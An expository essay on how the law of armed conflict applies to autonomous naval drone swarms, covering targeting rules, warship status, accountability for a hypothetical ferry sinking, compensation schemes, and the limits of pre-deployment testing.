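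A neutral merchant ship may lose its protection from attack if it carries military materials for the enemy or sails in an enemy convoy. It may also lose protection if the attacker reasonably suspects it of breaching a blockade and it clearly refuses to stop after a warning. Before attacking a ship because of its cargo, a force must move the passengers and crew to safety if it can. The manual also forbids attacks in neutral waters, so a swarm near a neutral coast needs a boundary that its software cannot relax.

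Under the San Remo Manual, the same law applies inside and outside a closed zone, so a vessel does not become a target just by being in a closed bay. A closure can help a commander take precautions by reducing the number of civilian boats, but a fishing crew that missed the announcement is still protected.

### Surrender and people in the water

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949, which every state has ratified, protects wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of armed forces at sea. Additional Protocol I defines the shipwrecked as people, military or civilian, who are in peril on the water and refrain from any hostile act. A marine clinging to a capsized landing craft is therefore protected, but one wading ashore with a rifle to join the fight is not. Both may appear on an infrared camera as a warm head above the water.

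After a fight, each side must take all possible measures to search for and collect the shipwrecked. A small drone cannot pull anyone aboard, but it can report where people are, which will make it harder for a commander to justify leaving them.

A crew might surrender by stopping its engines, lowering its flag or taking to life rafts. If a swarm's software recognises none of these signals, the crew has no way to surrender once an attack begins. This alone may not make the swarm unlawful, because a missile fired from over the horizon cannot recognise a surrender either. However, a drone that watches a boat for ten minutes, unlike the missile, has time to detect these signals, and its designers could program it to do so.

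### When the fight reaches the shore

A landing moves from the looser naval rules to the stricter land rules. The table compares Kraska's reading of the law at sea with the San Remo Manual's stricter version and the protocol's rules on land.

| Question | At sea, looser reading | At sea, stricter reading | On land |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a military objective? | Includes war-sustaining objects | Protocol's definition | Protocol's definition |
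| Which precautions? | Reasonable | All feasible | All feasible |
| Do civilians in or aboard the target count? | Not aboard a warship | No stated exception | Yes |

The United States differs from the last column in using its broader definition of a military objective on land too.

The protocol covers sea warfare that may affect civilians on land, so the legal standard can change offshore rather than at the waterline. A strike on a boat 50 metres from a village quay could fall under the land rules, while a strike on the same boat far out in the bay might not. At 30 knots, the boat could cover the nearly two kilometres between those places in two minutes, and a drone chasing it would move from one legal standard to the other without any new order.

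Switching targets can have the same effect. A swarm sent to attack boats might detect a gun beside a house and assign a drone to attack it, even though the commander had assessed only the risks to people on the water. Applying the land standard to the whole operation would avoid this problem. Commanders would lose some freedom at sea, but they would probably have little to lose in a bay with a village on its shore.

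### Can a boat without a crew be a warship?

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries their external marks, is commanded by a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

The US *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* and the Newport Manual both hold that neither the officer nor the crew has to be on board. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), the new edition makes clear that even a vessel operating independently of human decisions can have a commander and crew on another ship or ashore. But under that edition, the expendable, explosive-laden boats that Russia and Ukraine use are weapons, not warships.

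*From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, disagrees. It accepts that an uncrewed boat can be a ship and have a remote commander, but concludes that Article 29 requires a crew on board. It also notes that Article 29 does not distinguish between expendable boats and others. RSIS (2024) argues that an uncrewed boat may not even be a ship, because Article 94 of the convention requires ships to have crews. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, a critique from the Chinese think tank SCSPI, objects that a drone does not become a warship just because it is called one.

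Article 29 requires a crew but does not say that it must be on board. The requirement grew out of the abolition of privateering in 1856, when states agreed to stop licensing private ships to fight. Sailors who operate a boat from shore under military discipline still meet the aim of keeping fighting out of private hands, which favours the US reading. Opponents can reply that earlier drafters had no reason to mention location, because a crew could only be on its ship. The US reading is also harder to apply to a swarm. If three sailors supervise 40 boats that mostly direct themselves, it is doubtful that they are the crew of each one.

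Whether a drone boat is a warship or only a weapon matters most for belligerent rights, the special powers that states have in a war at sea, which include stopping, searching and capturing merchant ships. Only warships may exercise these rights, as the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* explains. If a drone boat is only a weapon, a warship can still launch it at a lawful target, just as it can launch a torpedo, but the drone boat could not enforce a blockade in its own right. Even with warship status, it would probably need people to board a merchant ship and inspect the cargo.

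A drone boat's legal status also matters before a war begins, because a warship generally has a right of innocent passage through another state's coastal waters and a weapon has no navigational rights. Sending the boat to scout a foreign beach would be hard to defend as innocent passage even if it counted as a warship. The rules on whom it may attack are the same whatever its status.

### The 1907 rules on naval mines

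A naval mine stays armed after the crew that laid it has left, and it explodes when anything sets it off. After the Russo-Japanese War, states tried to limit this danger in the 1907 Hague Convention VIII. The convention bans free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss. The convention's core principles have become customary law.

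The convention requires built-in safeguards because nobody may be present to correct a mistake. *From technology to law* proposes a similar rule that would require uncrewed sea drones to neutralise themselves within an hour of losing contact with their operators. An hour seems far too long for a swarm, because a drone boat at 30 knots could travel more than 55 kilometres in that time, while a mine drifting at one knot would travel less than two.

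Later rules add duties that could suit a swarm better. Under the San Remo Manual, a state must record where it lays mines and provide safe alternative routes for neutral shipping. It must also give notice of armed mines unless they can detonate only against military objectives. By analogy, a force whose swarm might attack a fishing boat by mistake should warn local shipping. This would be difficult before a secret landing, but the force could still issue the warning when the attack begins.

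The precedent has limits. Unlike a mine, which stays near where it was laid, a swarm can search for targets and follow them into a harbour. The 1907 convention also concerns simple contact mines, whereas modern mines can be much more like a swarm. Turkey's Malaman mine can reportedly identify and classify ships and determine when to explode.

### Must a human make these judgements?

Lawyers agree that a commander remains bound by the law when using a swarm. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* compares using a swarm with ordering an artillery strike, to which the same principles apply. But lawyers disagree about how much the commander may leave to software.

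One position is that existing law already requires human judgement about particular attacks. The protocol places its duties on people who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and the US handbook requires the commander's "honest and reasonable estimate" of the harm. Software can count people on a deck, but it cannot hold a legal duty or decide the military value of a landing. On this view, the comparison with artillery is incomplete. A gunner's commander usually knows the intended target, whereas the ICRC (2026) points out that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine the target in advance.

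The opposing position is that the law regulates how an attack is carried out but does not require a person to choose each target. A commander must judge whether the weapon can attack lawfully in a given place and for a given time. If it can, no treaty rule expressly requires a person to approve each strike. The mine convention supports this view, because states chose to regulate weapons that explode without a human decision instead of banning them all. Wood's reading of distinction also fits this view.

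In *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, Sari discusses a case reported by the head of a Ukrainian drone company, in which Ukraine tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in mid-2024. Such a test could be lawful on the second view if the area held no civilians and the drones could avoid attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers. The first view would also require the people who launched the drones to know enough about the likely targets to make the legal judgements themselves.

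The second position fits the wording of existing treaties better, but it allows less autonomy than it may seem to. A commander cannot make a serious judgement about proportionality without knowing roughly what the swarm will attack and who will be nearby. An assessment before launch may be enough on an empty stretch of sea, but in a bay with a ferry and a fishing fleet it goes out of date within minutes, and a person would often have to look again before each strike.

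## Who is responsible when a swarm hits the wrong target?

When a swarm kills civilians by mistake, the people who designed, tested, bought and launched it may each have contributed to the error. The law offers several ways to hold someone responsible, from a war crimes trial to a payment to the victims' families. Each requires different proof, so a state may owe compensation even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

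### The sinking of a ferry

In this hypothetical case, a commander has authorised a swarm to attack enemy troop carriers in a bay for 30 minutes during a landing. One supervisor can stop any attack. At dusk, 18 minutes after launch, a ferry carrying 140 evacuees leaves a village quay. The software labels it a troop carrier and assigns the attack to drone 4, whose infrared camera could show who is on deck.

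The swarm loses drone 4 before the drone gets close enough to look at the ferry. The software reassigns the attack to drone 7, which has no infrared camera, and starts a 15-second countdown on the supervisor's screen. The supervisor is busy with a 20-second check of another contact and misses the countdown. Drone 7 sinks the ferry, and 60 people die.

Six people could have prevented this:

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
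|---|---|---|
| Developer | Drones bid for attacks on travel time alone | Barred drones without infrared cameras from taking over |
| Tester | At dusk the software labelled 8 percent of crowded ferries as troop carriers | Put this in the summary instead of an annex |
| Procurement official | Half the drones had no infrared camera, and there was only one supervisor's screen | Paid for more cameras and a second screen |
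| Supplier of target data | An evacuation ferry would sail that evening | Warned the commander at once instead of waiting for the nightly update |
| Commander | Civilians might flee by sea, and the test summary gave 95 percent accuracy | Read the annex, or required approval for attacks on large vessels |
| Supervisor | Alerts sometimes overlapped | Interrupted the other check |

The tester knew about the errors and the supplier of target data knew about the evacuation, but neither knew about both. The commander launched the swarm without knowing about either. Nobody had the understanding that the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires.

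### An unlawful attack or a lawful one that went wrong?

*The conduct of hostilities attack effects and criminal accountability* argues that deaths alone do not make an attack unlawful, because its legality depends on the judgement behind the decision to attack.

With slightly different facts, the sinking could have been a lawful attack that went wrong. Suppose the enemy had moved troops on this ferry all week, nobody had announced an evacuation, and the tests had found no problem with ferries. Suppose also that an infrared scan of the ferry had missed the passengers because they were below deck. The commander would have taken sensible precautions and made a reasonable mistake.

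On the original facts, the attack was probably unlawful. The commander knew that civilians might flee by sea, and the force could have checked the ferry with another drone or left it alone. Attacking without checking would be a failure to take precautions, even though everyone involved wanted to hit a troop carrier. But a breach of the law of armed conflict is a war crime only if someone had a guilty state of mind, and on these facts, possibly no one did.

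The swarm also makes it harder to identify which human decision to judge. No person decided that drone 7 should attack the ferry. The last human decision was the launch 18 minutes earlier, so an investigator would have to ask whether the commander should have foreseen that the swarm could reassign a drone in this way and whether anyone had a real chance to stop it.

### Criminal liability and the dispute over recklessness

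*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that a war crime requires a person to act "willfully", which lawyers usually take to mean intentionally or recklessly. It quotes an ICRC commentary that describes a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. Someone who fails to think about the consequences is negligent.

A developer who programmed the swarm to sink ferries would clearly be guilty, and so would a commander who knew that the target was full of evacuees. Crootof thinks a person could also be liable for recklessly using, in a city, a weapon that cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets. The ferry case is harder because nobody wanted to kill civilians.

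The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a high standard. Unless another rule applies, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". Even if the commander had read the annex, knowing of an 8 percent chance of mislabelling a ferry is far from knowing that it will happen. But if 50 crowded ferries were due to cross at dusk during the campaign, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mislabelling would be about 98 percent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew the swarm would mislabel a ferry, even without knowing which one. The defence could reply that the supervisor was there to catch such errors, and that knowing a mistake is likely is different from choosing to attack civilians.

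A recklessness standard would make the commander's conviction more likely. A commander who had read the annex, expected evacuees and launched anyway would have accepted the risk, while one who had read only the summary might be merely negligent. This distinction gives commanders a reason not to read test reports. A court could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it would need evidence that the commander suspected a problem and avoided finding out.

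Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The ICRC's study of customary law holds that war crimes can be committed intentionally or recklessly, and Human Rights Watch used this standard after a US attack killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) argues that the case law supports the standard only in specific, limited conditions. The ICRC study cites one judgment for its rule, and that judgment concerned the abuse of detainees at a prison camp.

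*Galić* is a more relevant judgment. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in that case that a person can "wilfully" attack civilians by acting recklessly. Cox, a former US Army lawyer, considers the reasoning flawed because the judges relied on an earlier ICRC statement. If so, *Galić* gives little independent support to the ICRC's position. Cox also warns that a recklessness standard would turn many accidents into some of the most serious violations of international law. For the ferry's commander, the outcome could depend on which court heard the case.

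### Why the supervisor is hard to convict

Automation bias makes it harder to prove a supervisor's guilt. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) reviews experiments in which people aided by a machine did better than unaided people when the machine was right, but worse when it was wrong. Some pilots trusted automated warnings too much even after researchers told them the system could fail.

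A supervisor who believes a system's wrong label for a target may lack the state of mind that a war crime requires. The problem may get worse as systems become more reliable, because people check them less carefully and have less reason to expect an error. Coco asks whether the Patriot operators who shot down the British Tornado would have been criminally liable if the aircraft had been civilian.

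In the ferry case, the supervisor did not even form a belief about the target. If the supervisor had recognised the ferry and deliberately let the attack continue, the case for criminal liability would be much stronger. Requiring approval for each attack would help identify who authorised the strike, but that person could still have made an honest mistake.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, expects criminal law to focus more on failures to supervise and on whether people understood the risks they were taking. That shift would help only in some cases. Bo's earlier work found that people working with autonomous weapons would often not meet even a lower standard of intent, according to the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*.

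The developer and tester would be difficult to prosecute too. They acted long before the sinking, and a prosecutor would have to show that their conduct contributed to it in a way they could foresee. Bo also cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, who considers it unclear whether an attack caused by a system's failure counts as the user's act.

### Can a drone be a subordinate?

Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. It looks promising for swarms because many tribunals have required something like gross negligence from the commander, which is easier to prove than intent. Crootof lists what a prosecutor must show:

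- a subordinate committed a crime or was about to commit one;
- the commander had effective control over that subordinate;
- the commander knew, or had reason to know, about the crime;
- the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

Drone 7 does not fit the role of a subordinate. It cannot act wilfully, so it has not committed a crime, and a commander cannot usefully punish it. Crootof also doubts that a commander can have effective control over actions nobody can foresee, although a working stop command would give the commander in the ferry case at least some control.

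Courts could treat drones as subordinates under the doctrine of command responsibility only by dropping the requirement that a subordinate committed a crime. Commanders could then be criminally liable for negligence after any accident with a weapon, which the doctrine was never meant to allow. Lawmakers could create such an offence, but they should do so openly rather than by classing drones as soldiers.

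The supervisor is a real subordinate, but command responsibility does not apply if the supervisor has committed no crime. It would apply if the supervisor had knowingly let the ferry sink and the commander had then covered it up. The commander can also be directly liable for giving a criminal order, whatever the status of the drones.

### State responsibility without a guilty person

A state is responsible for an unlawful attack by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The conduct of the commander, the supervisor and the officer who supplied target data counts as the state's conduct. The victims' government would have to prove that the state had breached its obligations, but not which of the three was most at fault.

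The responsible state must then make full reparation. It cannot bring back the dead, but it can pay compensation, admit the breach, apologise and promise to change how it uses swarms. But if the sinking was a lawful attack that went wrong, the state would generally owe nothing under these rules.

Enforcement is the main weakness. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can decide a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. By Crootof's count, 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted that jurisdiction as generally compulsory in 2016. The families also depend on their own government to bring a claim, and it may drop a good one for political reasons.

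A state under legal pressure may compensate victims without admitting fault, as the United States did after the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, but the two countries settled in 1996, before the court ruled on who was responsible. The settlement provided $61.8 million for the victims' families. Crootof reports that the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

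### Military discipline

Armed forces can punish carelessness that is not a crime under international law. According to the ICRC commentary, failing to take precautions, especially failing to seek precise information, is punishable at least by disciplinary measures. In the ferry case, a force could reprimand the officer who delayed the warning, remove the commander, or retrain the supervisor. It could also discipline the tester and the procurement official if they were under its authority, but a civilian developer would usually answer to an employer.

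In 2016 the US military announced disciplinary measures against 16 people over the attack on a hospital in Kunduz, including reprimands and removal from command. It did not bring criminal charges, because its investigation had found that none of them knew they were attacking a hospital.

Discipline can therefore reach more people than a war crimes trial. But the force that caused the harm usually investigates itself, often in private, and may prefer blaming a junior officer to questioning an expensive weapon or a senior commander's plan. Discipline also does not compensate the victims' families.

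### Suing the state or the manufacturer

The families could bring a civil claim for money. According to an article on the legal site Rethinking SLIC, such claims do not require the state of mind needed for a war crime. The families might argue that the developer was negligent in letting a drone without an infrared camera take over the attack, or that this made the swarm a defective product.

Legal immunities often block these claims before a court considers the evidence. A state usually has immunity in another country's courts. In a 2012 case between Germany and Italy, the International Court of Justice held that this immunity covers claims over harm that a state's armed forces cause during armed conflict, even when the alleged violations are grave. The families might instead sue in the responsible state's own courts, but its law may protect it there too.

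US law, for example, bars claims arising from the combat activities of its armed forces in wartime. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims by relatives of people killed on Flight 655. The relatives had sued the government and companies involved in building the *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system, and the court held that the companies were also protected.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gives US manufacturers another defence. It can protect a company that followed reasonably precise, government-approved specifications and warned the government of any dangers only the company knew about. The developer might escape liability if the military had approved the drones' bidding rule. This defence would fail if the developer had hidden a known fault, although the bar on claims from combat might still apply.

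The military may be able to sue more easily than victims can. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that for victims, "You don't really have liability in war." Human Rights Watch (2015) also considers existing accountability mechanisms inadequate for fully autonomous weapons, and stresses that human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy.

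### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems no person can fairly be held responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the term to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced it in 2004. Manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but Matthias argued that they cannot control or foresee everything a learning machine does. Society must then either reject such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions.

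In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this problem to weapons. If a machine really chooses its own targets, he argued, neither its programmer nor its commander can fairly be blamed for a choice they did not make or foresee. The machine cannot be blamed either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, since a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

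Whether this applies to the ferry depends on what people could have foreseen. Nobody predicted that drone 7 would sink that ferry, but the tester knew the software mislabelled ferries, and the developer knew a less capable drone could take over an attack. A person does not have to predict an accident in detail to be responsible for taking an unreasonable risk. Sparrow's argument would be stronger if good testing had found no problem and the swarm had failed in a way no reasonable person could have expected.

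One view is that whoever deploys the weapon is responsible. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander keeps control in the relevant sense by choosing whether to activate it. This is a good answer to the claim that the machine acted alone, but a commander can have control without knowing enough to deserve blame. A commander who activates a well-tested weapon that fails unpredictably is less blameworthy than one who ignores a warning.

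Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar whose argument Bo summarises, replies that war already has such gaps. A missile can malfunction, or a soldier can honestly mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank, without anyone committing a crime. On this view, autonomous weapons create a new problem only if they make the gaps larger. If a swarm made fewer mistakes than human crews, it could reduce the number of deaths for which nobody is held responsible.

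Bo rejects the comparison between human and machine errors, because people and machines increasingly make errors together. The software mislabelled the ferry, but people had chosen the training images, the bidding rule and the number of supervisors. Bo also denies that the existing gap is inevitable, and points out that forces may use the word "mistake" to avoid examining repeated failures. So responsibility can be shared among the people who had some control, even if no one had full control.

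A third reply is that the state is responsible, because it chose to develop or buy the swarm and gains from using it. This explains who should compensate victims better than it explains who should be blamed. If a commander ignored a clear warning, for example, paying the victims' families would not be enough.

The ferry case therefore has a gap in criminal law, but hardly a complete moral gap, because several people failed to do things they reasonably could have done. There may be no one person whose failure was serious enough to justify a conviction for 60 deaths.

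### Many hands and the nearest operator

The "problem of many hands" arises when so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), citing the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, warns that responsibility may become too diffuse to have any effect.

Each person in the ferry case has an excuse. The developer can say that the military approved the bidding rule, and the tester can point to the annex. The procurement official had a limited budget, the supplier of target data followed the usual update schedule, the commander relied on the summary, and the supervisor was busy. Some of these excuses are reasonable, but accepting all of them would leave nobody with a reason to fix the problem.

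Dividing the blame equally would also be wrong. An investigator could ask how much each person knew, how easily they could have acted and whether acting was part of their job. The supplier of target data knew about the evacuation and could have prevented the sinking with one call. The developer could not have known about this ferry, but could have prevented the same failure in every future mission.

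Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied accidents involving automation, warns that the nearest operator may take too much of the blame, rather than nobody taking it. She found that as automated systems in aviation gained more control over flights, responsibility stayed with the pilot. She calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

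The ferry's supervisor could easily end up in that position. A log would show that a warning appeared for 15 seconds and the supervisor did nothing, but it might not show that checking a contact took 20 seconds or that the procurement official had bought only one screen. Bo describes a similar idea, the "forced error", a person's mistake that earlier failures in the system made inevitable. The system made the supervisor's mistake very likely but not quite inevitable, since a glance at the countdown might have been enough to prevent it.

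A fair inquiry would therefore start with the decisions that set the supervisor's workload, and would also examine whether a well-trained replacement would probably have made the same mistake. If so, punishing the supervisor would do little to prevent similar mistakes.

### Has anyone been prosecuted?

Bo wrote in May 2025 that no one had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system. Any account of how courts would apply the rules above is therefore still largely prediction.

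The claims over Flight 655 are a useful comparison, but people approved that missile launch. A case about a drone that chose its own target would raise new questions, including whether investigators could prove that the drone made the choice. The Ukrainian findings on the drone wreckage in Zaporizhzhia could matter if that incident reaches court.

### Advance control directives and named officers

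Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before using an autonomous system that they may be unable to supervise in real time. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. A military directive would describe the system's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions and missions it is approved for, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records it must keep. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from what the commander has authorised.

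To prepare the directive, the commander would work with lawyers, engineers and other experts, and practise in simulations that slow down fast decisions. In the ferry case, a simulation might have shown that the swarm could pass an attack to a drone without an infrared camera. The directive could then have required new approval for any such change, and forbidden attacks on large passenger vessels at dusk unless a person had examined them.

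The medical comparison also shows a weakness of this approach. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways the documents did not provide for. Conditions in battle can change even faster, and although a machine can be made to follow its limits, a directive cannot cover a danger that nobody thought to simulate.

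The commander who signs the directive would be a named accountable officer. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should also understand the directive for each autonomous system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. This makes it harder for everyone to blame someone else. But Devitt argues that a commander who receives misleading or partial information cannot be fully responsible for the decision. The commander in the ferry case, who saw only the 95 percent figure, might have signed in good faith.

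A better arrangement would name one person for each important decision. The tester would sign for the stated limits, another officer for the target data, and the commander for the launch. Each would need the authority to refuse, and enough time and information to decide whether to. Otherwise, naming officers could just shift the blame from the supervisor to someone of higher rank who also had little control.

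### War torts and compensation without proof of fault

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof proposed in 2016 that states be liable for "war torts", serious violations of the law of armed conflict that require reparation even if nobody committed a war crime. For autonomous weapons, this liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The state could reduce or avoid payment only by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

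Strict liability changes who bears the cost of an accident and can make safety measures worth paying for. Suppose each mission near a harbour has a 1 percent chance of killing 60 civilians, and the state must pay $200,000 for each death, whether or not it was negligent. The expected cost is $120,000 per mission. If a second supervisor costs $20,000 and halves the risk, the state saves $60,000 in expected payments and should hire one. If families have to prove negligence and succeed only one time in ten, the expected saving falls to $6,000, which is less than the supervisor costs.

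The state would also have a reason to fly fewer missions near harbours, because it could have to pay compensation even after a careful mission. But a government that expects to win a war by using its swarm may consider $120,000 a small price, so compensation cannot replace the rules on who may be attacked.

The 2016 proposal still requires a serious violation, so it might not cover the version of the ferry case in which a lawful attack went wrong. Crootof (2022), a later article also called *War Torts*, closes this gap by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. The state would then pay the families even if the commander had taken every precaution. The families would also not need to prove that the swarm was autonomous, which a state might deny because a supervisor was watching. *War Torts Autonomous Weapon Systems and Liability* addresses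 the problem of proving autonomy more narrowly, through a limited form of strict liability that also covers semi-autonomous weapons.

Crootof suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could bring claims for victims whose governments would not. States would have to agree to create it, and their record is discouraging. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. Crootof is more hopeful about weapons because states may be willing to pay if paying does not label them criminals.

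Some states make voluntary payments without admitting fault. Between 2001 and early 2007, the United States paid about $32 million to civilians injured in Afghanistan and Iraq and to the families of those killed. People can receive such payments without a long trial, but the state decides who gets them and how much. A fixed duty to compensate would give the families of those aboard the ferry a claim that did not depend on the goodwill of the force that sank it.

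## How can a swarm be tested beforehand and its actions reconstructed afterwards?

The ferry sank because several ordinary events happened at the same time, including the loss of an infrared drone at dusk while the supervisor was busy. Testers who examined each drone separately would not have seen this combination. An inquiry into the sinking would also need records from drones that may be in pieces on the seabed.

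### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) notes that this is one of the few rules of armed conflict that also apply in peacetime. Some states outside the protocol also carry out such reviews, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*.

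The treaty does not specify how to do the review. According to an ICRC guide, a reviewer cannot assess a weapon apart from its expected use. The same swarm might be lawful against warships on the open sea but unlawful in a fishing harbour, so a useful review would approve it only for stated conditions. The ICRC's undated *Review of new weapons* reports that only a few countries are known to have formal review procedures.

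To do this, a lawyer needs data from engineers on how often the swarm mislabels civilian boats, how far it strays from its permitted area and what it does without a communications link.

A good test score can still mislead the reviewer. If every hostile boat in a test was grey and every fishing boat was brightly painted, software that sorted boats by colour would get full marks. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies theories of knowledge to this problem and aims to make Article 36 reviews more systematic. One of these theories, the philosopher Robert Nozick's, holds that a person who knows a fact would not believe it if it were false. A tester could apply this idea by removing the gun from a grey boat and checking whether the software still labels the boat hostile.

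Devitt also describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and other intelligence. If it loses communications, its camera images alone may not justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. A review based only on tests with every communications link working would miss the conditions in which a swarm is most likely to act alone.

### Why testing one drone is not enough

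Ten drones have 45 possible radio links between pairs. If each link either works or fails, there are about 35 trillion combinations. Testing one per second would take more than a million years, even without varying the drones' positions, the weather or the order in which drones are lost.

Most of these patterns probably lead to similar behaviour, so testers can group them, for example by whether jamming has split the swarm. They can also choose trials that cover every pair of conditions. With ten yes-or-no conditions, such as "dusk" or "supervisor busy", six well-chosen trials can cover every pair, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. But those six trials might not include the combination of conditions that led to the ferry's sinking.

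Even a trial that included a crowded ferry at dusk would probably miss the error, because the software mislabelled only 8 percent of such ferries. Testers would have to stage this combination 36 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. They would also have to think of testing it, which is harder when the danger comes from emergent behaviour that nobody programmed into any single drone.

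Software updates can mean that earlier test results no longer apply. An improved recogniser might find more small boats, which would create more inspection tasks, drain batteries sooner and send more alerts to the supervisor. The swarm would behave differently even though the recogniser had passed its own tests and the task-allocation code had not changed. Engineers can rerun a stored set of missions after each update, but this mainly catches failures they already know about. Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not specify how large an update makes a weapon new. A sensible rule would require a fresh review whenever an update could change what the swarm attacks or which drone may take over an attack.

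### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a swarm completes 300 trial missions without a wrongful attack. If the true risk per mission is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent

A quick approximation is three divided by the number of trials. The true risk may be far below 1 percent, or even zero, but the trials cannot establish that. At a risk of 1 percent per mission, a campaign of 100 missions would have a 63 percent chance of at least one wrongful attack. Showing that the risk is much lower takes a long time:

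| Trials with no wrongful attack | Upper bound on the risk per mission | Time needed at two trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15 days |
| 300 | 1% | 5 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 41 years |

One wrongful attack in 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 percent. Engineers would presumably then fix the fault, but the fix would create a new version of the software, so they could not simply drop the failed trial and count the other 299 as evidence for it.

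The calculation also requires independent trials. If testers run ten missions a day for 30 days, and each day's weather makes all ten succeed or all ten fail, they have only 30 independent results and an upper bound of 9.5 percent. Similarly, 300 missions by 40 drones do not amount to 12,000 independent trials, because the drones share software and can fail together.

The trials must also represent real missions. If a tenth of missions take place at dusk, a representative set of 300 includes only 30 at dusk. Even if all 30 succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate at dusk is 9.5 percent. A commander who plans to land at dusk needs that figure more than the overall one.

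### Simulation and mathematical proof

A simulator can run 100,000 missions without risking a boat. If none contains a wrongful attack, the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.003 percent on the share of missions with one, but this bound applies only to the simulated world. If the simulated fishing boats never carry racks of rods, another million missions will not reveal that the software mistakes the rods for guns.

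Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. Testers can simulate rare combinations of events, such as losing the infrared drone while the supervisor is busy, and repeat any failure on the water. They can also run the same missions in the simulator and at sea and compare the results. If 2 percent of messages are lost in the simulator and 15 percent at sea, engineers need to correct the simulator before relying on its results for jamming.

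Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property in every case the proof covers. This avoids the limits of testing only a sample of cases. For example, an engineer might prove that the software never unlocks a weapon while the drone's calculated position is outside the bay. But if a false satellite signal makes the drone miscalculate its position, it could still attack outside the bay without violating the proven property.

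Proofs about a swarm often depend on assumptions about its messages. An engineer might prove that two drones never hold the same attack task, provided every message arrives within one second. If jamming delays or blocks messages, that proof no longer applies. A proof that each drone locks its weapon after ten seconds without contact is safer to rely on, because it depends only on the drone's own clock and software.

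Nobody can prove in this way that a recogniser never labels a ferry as a troop carrier, because nobody can mathematically define every possible image of a ferry. For some networks, engineers can prove that small changes in brightness won't alter the label on a particular image, but this gives little assurance about a ferry seen from a new angle with evacuees on its roof.

### Two accidents off California

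In August 2025 David Jeans of Reuters described two accidents during US Navy drone-boat tests off California that summer. In one, in July, a boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of one boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed and hitting a wave before the collision.

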